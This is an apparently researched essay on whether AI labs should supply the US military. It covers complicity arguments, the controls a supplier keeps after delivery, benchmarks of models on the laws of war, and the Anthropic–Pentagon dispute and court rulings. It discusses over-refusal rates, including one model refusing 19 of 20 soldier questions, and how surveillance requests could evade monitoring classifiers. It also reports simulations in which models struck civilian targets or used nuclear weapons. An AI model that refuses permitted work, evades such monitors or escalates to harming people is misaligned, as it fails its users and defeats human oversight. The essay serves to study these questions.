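- If British weapons are cheaper, the Saudis can afford more of them.
- Britain gives up the chance to refuse together with countries such as Germany and Denmark. Even if some sellers remained, less competition would probably raise prices. A refusal can also hold up other countries' sales: when Germany stopped exporting, British politicians complained that BAE Systems could not deliver its jointly built Typhoon jets.
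- The sales appear to break the Arms Trade Treaty, which weakens a new and fragile set of rules.
- Continued sales signal to the Saudis, and to other governments, that they can behave brutally and still find willing partners. A replacement would not have sent this signal in Britain's place, because other sellers are already sending it too.

Even covering these costs may not be enough. People who can rescue others from severe harm without unreasonable sacrifice have a duty to do so, and influence makes a seller better able to rescue people. Christensen concludes that Britain would have to keep using its influence until doing so required an unreasonable sacrifice.

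He concludes that the argument does not justify Britain's sales. The Saudis went on fighting viciously, so Britain either had no real influence or wasted it, and the sales did real harm. He leaves open whether another argument could defend the sales, such as that the Saudis were helping to repel unjust aggression. He also says that a seller that used its influence much better might pass the test.

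For AI labs, the burden of proof should depend on the task. Helping a democratic government's analysts summarise documents needs no special justification, but helping with unlawful surveillance does. As with France and Australia, it is also uncertain who would replace a lab that refused. If Anthropic had assumed in 2024 that its replacement would be xAI, it would have set itself a low standard. In fact, OpenAI stepped in first and then added limits on surveillance.

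Anthropic's presence did not keep xAI out. Both companies won Pentagon awards in July 2025, so at most Anthropic took some work that xAI would otherwise have done. A lab that defends its contract by pointing to its influence also has to be willing to use that influence when doing so puts the contract at risk. Anthropic did this in February 2026 and lost its place as a result.

### Taking part in someone else's wrong

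A supplier that prevents something worse may still be taking part in a wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) describe complicity as contributing to wrongdoing that is mainly someone else's, whether or not the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions are that people contribute voluntarily and that they know, or are at fault for not knowing, both that they are contributing and what is wrong with what they contribute to. How serious the complicity is depends on their responsibility, how central and close their contribution was, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's aims.

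A supplier is no less complicit because someone else would willingly take its place. *An ethical defense of safer supply* cites a similar analysis by Gregory Mellema, in which someone who sells a gun for a murder is complicit even if the killer could have got one elsewhere. But the replacement may affect whether the sale was justified. Lepora and Goodin hold that a complicit act, though wrong in itself, might be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A careful supplier could adopt this as a franker defence than "it makes no difference". It is also more demanding, because it would not cover a lab that could win the same rule by lobbying from outside.

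General-purpose models make complicity hard to judge because the same model can draft a budget and help rank targets. A developer is complicit only in what a customer agency does wrong, and when the developer signs the contract, it can foresee kinds of use but not particular operations. Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the developer could have asked or chose an arrangement that kept it from finding out.

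The other tests give different results for different labs. Claude's role in Maven was much closer to the use of force than summarizing documents is, although Palantir was an intermediary between Anthropic and the analysts. OpenAI's cleared engineers work directly with the government, which brings the company closer to any misuse but also gives it a better chance of stopping that misuse. Anthropic adapted Claude Gov for national security work, so it can't say that the agencies merely found a use for a neutral tool, but its red lines show that it did not share the aim of the two uses it barred. A company that accepts an any-lawful-use clause doesn't necessarily endorse every lawful use, but it would struggle to argue that a harmful one was unforeseeable.

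### If every supplier can say it

Glover pointed out that every hired killer, and every torturer for a brutal police force, could use this excuse, because somebody will always take the job. Every AI supplier could use it too. Some suppliers might also say that their own part is too small to matter, which is a separate claim and easier to answer.

Glover answered this argument with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

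Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a proof for cases like this. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine causes a victim discomfort at a level equal to the number of raised hands. Level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim cannot tell any level from the next. The excuse for raising a hand rests on two assumptions: that no single step up is worse for the victim, and that an act is permissible if it leaves the victim no worse off whatever everyone else does. Elga asks us to compare two fair lotteries for setting the machine:

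- Lottery A picks a level from 0 to 999.
- Lottery B picks a level from 1 to 1,000.

We can match the outcomes so that B always comes out one level above A. The two assumptions then imply that giving the victim B instead of A is permissible. But the lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and differ only in that B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 1,000 where A has the same chance of level 0. B is clearly worse for the victim, and nothing else is at stake, so choosing it cannot be permissible. At least one of the assumptions must be false.

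The proof answers a lab's claim that its contract adds too little to an arms race to count, but not the claim that another lab would take its place. If someone else raises a hand whenever one person doesn't, the machine runs at the same level.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute that lab's argument either. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts, so it becomes "what if everyone sold when someone else would otherwise have sold?" The answer is then the same as for a single seller. If we leave out what others will do, we can reach dangerous conclusions, such as that one country should disarm alone because it would be good if all countries did.

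A better reply is that "someone *worse* would do it" cannot be true of every supplier. The least careful supplier has no worse competitor, and the others can use the argument only if their work would otherwise go to someone less careful. When Altman defended OpenAI's deal in March 2026, he assumed that the alternative was a company that would do whatever the government wanted. If OpenAI had refused, the Pentagon might have turned to xAI, but it might also have gone back to Anthropic and accepted its limits. If it would have gone back to Anthropic, OpenAI's deal displaced a supplier with firmer red lines, though OpenAI considers its own safeguards stronger.

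Equally careful labs might prevent harm by refusing together even when none could do so by refusing alone. Suppose either of two labs could supply an agency, causing 100 units of harm. If both refuse, a more reckless but less capable rival supplies it instead and causes 60. Each lab can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing, yet together they could prevent 40 units of harm. If the rival would cause 150, a joint refusal would increase the harm, and the argument for selling would hold for the pair as well as for each lab.

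In the first of these situations, a lab has little reason to refuse alone unless the side effects are large. But it has reason to ask whether the other lab would refuse too, and to offer to refuse if so. If a lab says it sells only because others would, but never makes such an offer, we have reason to doubt its explanation. OpenAI did ask the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms for selling, but that isn't an offer to refuse if others do.

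## What a careful supplier can control after its model is handed over

The case for selling depends on a careful supplier's model, or the terms attached to it, leading to less harm than a rival's would. That requires the supplier's care to have some effect once officers and analysts are using the model on networks the company can't access.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had opposite incentives when describing how much control they kept. The Pentagon claimed Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, so Anthropic wanted to show in court how little it could do after delivery. Its account came mainly from a declaration by its head of public sector. The government did not rebut the declaration, and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the main facts as undisputed. OpenAI wanted to show that it had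 kept a lot of control, because critics thought it had conceded too much. Nobody outside has been able to check OpenAI's account against the full contract.

### Trained behaviour

Before handing over a model, the developer trains it to help with some requests and refuse others. This trained behavior is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it goes wherever the model goes and needs no connection to the developer.

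A model trained to refuse certain requests can judge them only from the information in front of it, which is often too little. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of a tax authority staffed by AI. A model told to audit someone might have no way of knowing that officials picked that person for political reasons, while a human tax inspector might learn this from the news.

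Training can also make a model refuse too much. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An agency with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects needs a model that refuses less, as Claude Gov does, but that model will also answer an official who has a bad reason for asking.

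The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon later said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The government blacked out the entire matching passage in the February contract for classified networks. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but not that OpenAI provided them.

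Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model that no longer refuses requests just because they contain ordinary military vocabulary. Without a list of the requests the Pentagon had in mind, we can't tell which.

### Testing before release

Developers test their own models, but on classified networks the customer uses its own tests to decide whether a model goes into service. Before each new Claude model went into service, cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security checks and their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests and only responded to feedback and requests.

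Tests like these can show that a model makes too many mistakes for a task, but not whether an official will later use a reliable model for something the supplier forbids. They may also miss a deliberately hidden fault. The court observed that many IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

Fixing a problem that appears after delivery takes time. Because Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software, it has to train a replacement, which then goes through the same approval process.

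### Written limits on use

A usage policy works only if the customer obeys it, and it gives the supplier no way to check. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The remaining limits, including the company's two red lines, were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts.

The company would therefore have had to hear about a breach from someone else, such as a contractor, journalist or whistleblower. Even asking questions was risky. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary, an Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in an operation while speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. The company did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. Michael still cited the episode as a reason for calling Anthropic a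 supply chain risk.

A supplier's rules may have some effect even if it can't enforce them, because many officials follow written limits without being watched. The Pentagon would also have had less reason to fight over two bans if it had expected everyone to ignore them. But it objected on principle to any company setting limits, so the fight doesn't show that it planned either banned use.

OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic refused. OpenAI's published wording allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. They also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that existing rules require a person to approve.

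Limits of this kind can go beyond existing law, though critics object that they only restate it. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth about the contracts that no law stops the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen it. The published wording supports this only in part. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive, but in a sentence about testing weapons systems. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" and gives no date.

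OpenAI's terms on surveillance were weak at first but improved. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws and orders. On 2 March, after days of criticism, OpenAI announced another clause, which prohibits its system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon agreed that this covers tracking people with commercially acquired data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

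The part about commercial data matters because, according to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires vast datasets that include Americans' personal information. A contract that only repeated the law might have let the Pentagon analyze all of that data with AI. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it unclear what happens to Americans' data that the Pentagon collects while monitoring someone else. The new clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could read it as forbidding only what was already illegal.

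A commenter on Barak's post made a general version of this objection, arguing that if the Pentagon insists it gave up only what was already illegal, and the wording allows that reading, nobody can be sure the contract requires anything more. Barak answered that the contract matters mainly as a shared understanding of what the models will be used for, and that the real test will be the safeguards and monitoring. This is a reasonable defence of the deal, but it means that OpenAI's claim to be careful depends mostly on its technical controls.

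The public has also seen only parts of the contract. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets and that a spokesperson, when asked for specific language, sent links to earlier statements. The unpublished clauses could strengthen or weaken the published ones.

### Programs that flag or block requests

A developer can run classifiers, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and estimate whether a request breaks the rules. The developer can set them to record the request, alert a person or block the answer. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that sometimes intervene.

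Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores, but it could not block anything or change how the model behaved, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

OpenAI claims to keep far more control. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says other labs have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes Claude Gov. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this control is the biggest difference between its arrangement and Anthropic's.

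Even a classifier that works as intended may not recognise surveillance. Another commenter on Barak's post argued that a request made for mass surveillance could look just like ordinary data analysis. The harm would be visible only across many requests, and the commenters assumed that OpenAI would not be allowed to keep the prompts, which would make such patterns hard to find. This commenter thought it would be "a big stretch" to give OpenAI even a 50% chance of stopping the Pentagon if it set out to conduct mass surveillance by legal means.

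Barak replied that the scale of mass surveillance also makes it easier to catch. Someone trying to trick the model into helping would have to succeed repeatedly without being noticed, so the safeguards would not have to be perfect. He conceded that surveillance would need different methods from those OpenAI uses against biological and cyber threats. He was glad that the intelligence agencies were excluded for now, because legitimate work there might be harder to tell from abuse.

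His argument is persuasive when misuse requires tricking the model, but it doesn't help much when each request looks innocent and the model just answers it. OpenAI would then need to count and compare requests over time, and it has not said whether it can do that on a classified network.

### Hosting

Whoever runs the computers that host a model can decide which version people use, whether the classifiers stay on and when to shut the service down. Claude reached the classified networks through Amazon and Palantir. Anthropic only provided the model and, once it was in place, could not "access, alter, or shut down" it.

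OpenAI says its cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on an "edge" device, such as a computer on board a drone. Barak doubted that anyone would have flown a killer drone with a large cloud model anyway. An autonomous drone is useful mainly because it keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link, so it has to carry its own model. Cloud hosting therefore prevents a use that was already unlikely, but it doesn't stop a model from helping people choose targets, which Barak accepted OpenAI's models might eventually do.

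Keeping the weights off other people's machines also prevents customers from compressing the model. Engineers often compress a model to fit it onto a small computer, by storing its weights less precisely. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affected three small models' compliance with the laws of war. Llama-3.2-3B made lawful recommendations 31% of the time at full precision and only 7.5% of the time after the heaviest compression. The other two also got much worse. If large models behave similarly, a customer could damage a supplier's safety training without meaning to.

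But a supplier that can switch off a model also endangers an army that depends on it. In his memo justifying the blacklisting, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future update. If OpenAI's account of its deal is right, the Pentagon has given it the power to block requests, which Anthropic never had.

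### Cleared company staff

OpenAI says cleared safety researchers and the engineers it sends to help the government will be "in the loop". People who know what a project is for can notice misuse that a classifier would miss. An engineer who has sat in on planning meetings may realise that a harmless-looking query about phone records is part of something larger.

OpenAI's cleared staff can notice misuse only on projects they know about, and officials who wanted to get around the safeguards would have no reason to tell them. Secrecy also limits whom they could warn, because most of their colleagues have no clearance. OpenAI has not explained whether its staff can stop a use they object to or only report it.

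These employees are also there to make the technology useful to the military. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in conflict, said after the release of more than 400 pages of the labs' 2025 contract papers that company engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. An engineer who has spent months building such a system may understand its dangers better than anyone, but may also be reluctant to see it shut down.

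### The right to end the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, as with any contract. But Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law quoted by a commenter on Barak's post, said that, with limited exceptions, a contractor can't terminate a government contract just because the government has breached it. OpenAI may have negotiated broader rights if it used a more flexible agreement called an "other transaction", but Tillipman said that outsiders don't know whether it did.

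The commenter added that vague limits make this remedy even weaker. A company that ends a contract and then fails to persuade a court that there was a breach could owe very large damages, so it might hesitate even if it thought it had an 80% chance of winning. Barak thought the dispute was very unlikely to reach court, and that if it did, the case would be a good way to expose the surveillance.

Being able to terminate the contract over a breach would be a real benefit, but the company has to discover the breach first. Termination also takes the model away from everyone who was using it properly. Its effect depends on how the model is hosted. OpenAI could presumably stop running a cloud service. Anthropic could have withheld new models and support, but it could not have turned off the Claude models that the Pentagon already had.

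### What Google and xAI agreed to

To judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic is the more careful supplier, we need to know what terms their rivals accepted, but we have little information about them. The Pentagon described its agreements with eight companies in May, including Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, as allowing "lawful operational use". By July it had not given the contract language to Congress or the public. Warren asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and how those terms differed from the ones xAI had accepted for classified work in February.

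Google may have obtained some limits. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), which relays an April report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes a deal that covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. This evidence is thin and second-hand. The reported deal is compatible with the Pentagon's description if Google's exclusions are worded like OpenAI's, to apply only where existing rules do.

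In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of companies other than OpenAI. Nobody has published xAI's terms. The company may have accepted no limits, as Altman implied when he predicted that a rival would do whatever the government wanted, but Altman had a deal to defend.

### Whether careful suppliers' models behave better

Training is the only one of these controls that still works if the customer hosts the model and keeps its prompts secret. Several researchers have compared different labs' models on military tasks, but they all used public versions.

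Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields and military targets close to protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three AI models used them to judge whether each recommendation was lawful. The results for the six larger models were:

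| Model | Developer | Lawful recommendations | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 75.6% | 5.1% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the harm ratio in the displacement formula. If harm is proportional to the share of unlawful recommendations, Gemini does nearly twice as much harm per task as Claude (15% against 8%). Supplying Claude then reduces total harm if Gemini would otherwise have done more than about 53% of the work. If the rival is instead GPT-5.4 Pro, with a share of 11.5%, the break-even point is about 70%.

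The estimate is shaky because the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models being tested, while Gemini was not a judge. Claude also gave the best tactical advice, and models that noticed the legal problem usually followed the law, so its lead may come more from ability than from Anthropic's caution. Fewer unlawful strikes are a benefit either way, but an advantage based on ability would disappear as soon as a less careful company built a more capable model.

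Refusals were a poor guide to lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude but gave more unlawful advice. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

On simpler questions, the careful labs' models have no lead. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or old, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both scored 95.4%, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8% and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1%. Choosing the right rule from three options is much easier than applying it in a confused situation, so the test probably understates the differences between models.

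Larger differences between models appeared when they had to make a series of decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets, and their tolerance for civilian deaths rose as the conflicts went on. The study shows that the choice of model can matter, but it didn't include Claude or Grok, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's model is safer than xAI's.

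*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) includes Grok in a test of 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that the veterans thought a model might refuse. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of them with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6%, Grok 4 answered 42.1% and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. The test measured only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was lawful, so the results don't show that OpenAI is far more careful than the other companies or that Anthropic is no more careful than xAI. The test also comes from EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and regards refusals as a defect. Still, a model that refused 19 out of 20 such questions would be of little use to soldiers, which makes the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" easier to understand.

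The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell.

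Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Claude also threatened strategic nuclear strikes more often than the others but never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose one, and GPT-5.2 ended up in one twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

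GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, because it lost all four of its games against other models in that setting. A supplier or agency could make the same mistake by testing a model only in calm conditions before it is used in a crisis.

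Payne's games don't rank the companies by safety. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so a single appearance changes a percentage by about seven points. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the story. Claude Sonnet 4 was older than GPT-5.2. A model that plays a president trying to win a game may also behave differently when it answers an analyst's question.

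None of these researchers tested Claude Gov or the models that OpenAI runs on classified networks. The Pentagon could test them, because it had Claude and its possible replacements available during the same months. Warren asked what testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on the same task. The Pentagon's announcement of the May agreements had cited more than 1.3 million users in five months as evidence of success.

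## How much bargaining power a supplier has

Most controls a supplier might keep after delivery need the customer's consent. The Pentagon has to accept the usage policy, let the classifiers run and agree on who hosts the model. If supplying the Pentagon gives a careful company influence, as defenders of the practice say, that influence should show in the terms the Pentagon accepts.

### When a buyer accepts conditions

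Whether an agency accepts a supplier's conditions depends on two quantities. The supplier's advantage, A, is how much more the agency gets from this supplier than from the next best vendor, after allowing for price and the trouble of switching. The burden of the conditions, c, is how much value the agency loses because of them, for example through forbidden uses, delays and doubts about what is allowed. The agency accepts if c is less than A.

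Suppose a supplier's conditions reduce the value of its product to the agency by 10 units. If the supplier's advantage over the next vendor is 30, the agency accepts the conditions and is still 20 better off than if it switched. If the advantage is only 5, accepting would leave the agency 5 worse off, so it switches. A supplier's advantage can drop from 30 to 5 just because a rival releases a better model.

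A supplier's bargaining power comes partly from the difficulty of switching. An agency that has built its software around one model will make large concessions to avoid rebuilding it in a hurry. This power is hard to use, though, because the agency must believe the supplier might leave suddenly, and a company that cares about the people relying on its product may not want to threaten that.

A condition may also cost the agency more than it seems to in a single contract. If eight vendors will ask for whatever the agency grants to one, a condition that costs 10 per contract could cost 80 in total, which would outweigh even an advantage of 30.

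The supplier has its own sums to do. Say the contract is worth 10 to it, and giving up the conditions would cost it 25 in reputation, staff loyalty and regret at doing something it thinks is wrong. Its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no deal, is worth 0. Signing without the conditions would leave it at −15, so it refuses. If the agency threatens a penalty of 20 for refusing, the outside option falls to −20 and giving in becomes the better choice. A supplier that cares more about its conditions will still refuse:

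| Cost to the supplier of giving up its conditions | Result of giving in | Result of refusing, no penalty | Result of refusing, penalty of 20 | Choice under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −15 | 0 | −20 | Gives in |
| 40 | −30 | 0 | −20 | Refuses |

An agency that punishes a supplier loses the vendor it preferred, may have to defend itself in court, and may make other companies more reluctant to work with it. But the punishment also shows every other vendor the consequences of refusing, which might matter more to the agency than the contract in dispute.

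### From contract talks to an ultimatum

At first Anthropic had enough bargaining power to keep its conditions. Claude was for a time the only model of its kind on classified networks, and the Pentagon used it under a policy that contained both red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not then consider those limits a security risk. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and its 2025 award.

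The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei's arguments were largely technical. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were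 based on knowledge of how the models behave and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose, which in the terms of the model means that it had a great deal to lose by giving in.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. This was considerate, but it gave up much of Anthropic's leverage from switching costs, because the Pentagon could then plan for an orderly exit.

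Anthropic may also have made its conditions harder for the Pentagon to accept by trying to be flexible. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The judge described this as an offer to permit exceptions. An officer might well prefer a flat ban, which is at least possible to plan around, to a rule that could require calling a company in the middle of an operation.

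On 9 January Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required the any-lawful-use clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not grant Anthropic an exception without departing from his department's policy. If he had, other vendors could have asked for the same exception.

Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. News reports described the negotiations and quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity in their emails. It probably made a compromise harder, because everyone would now see which side gave way.

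Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic didn't agree to allow all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

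The two threats are consistent as bargaining moves, because a designation would make refusal painful and the Defense Production Act would remove the option to refuse. They contradict each other as descriptions of Anthropic, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

In his reply on 26 February, Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested.

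### How large the penalty was

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that included Amazon, whose cloud had made Claude available on the classified networks.

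Civilian agencies had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance, but they began cutting off Claude the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed within days, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. His main support was a four-page memo by Michael, dated the day before. Michael wrote that during the talks Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. He cited its insistence on terms stricter than the law, its supposed demand for an approval role in operations, its hostility in the press and an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude.

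On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael read Anthropic's latest draft and emailed Amodei again, writing, "I think we are very close here." If Michael believed his own memo, it is hard to see why he would have wanted a contract with the company two days later. The email makes more sense if the designation was partly meant to get better terms. It is unclear from the email which side had moved, and no agreement followed.

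The penalty may have cost Anthropic several times what the contract was worth. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary and docket of one of the lawsuits, records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The company was asking a court for emergency relief, so it had reason to give a high figure. But its Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that it either valued the two limits very highly or expected the courts to remove much of the penalty.

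### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each statute has its own route to review. The laws look alike but define a supply chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
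| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In March the district judge, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic and blocked the measures before her while the case went on. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. But on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

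Lin's final ruling in August found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misused the first statute. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It still said it had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's behaviour in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views. Lin thought officials didn't really fear sabotage, since Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential and Michael had gone on negotiating. Under the ruling, the Pentagon remained "undisputedly free" to choose another vendor.

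At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges had already seemed inclined to accept the Pentagon's distrust as a reason. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the second statute. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. According to Bot Mutiny's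 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the record connected this dispute to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The majority read "manipulate" to cover openly controlling what a product does, even without a bad motive. It was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also didn't matter to the majority that Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed model. Each new version gives the company a chance to change Claude's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon can't be expected to use an old version forever.

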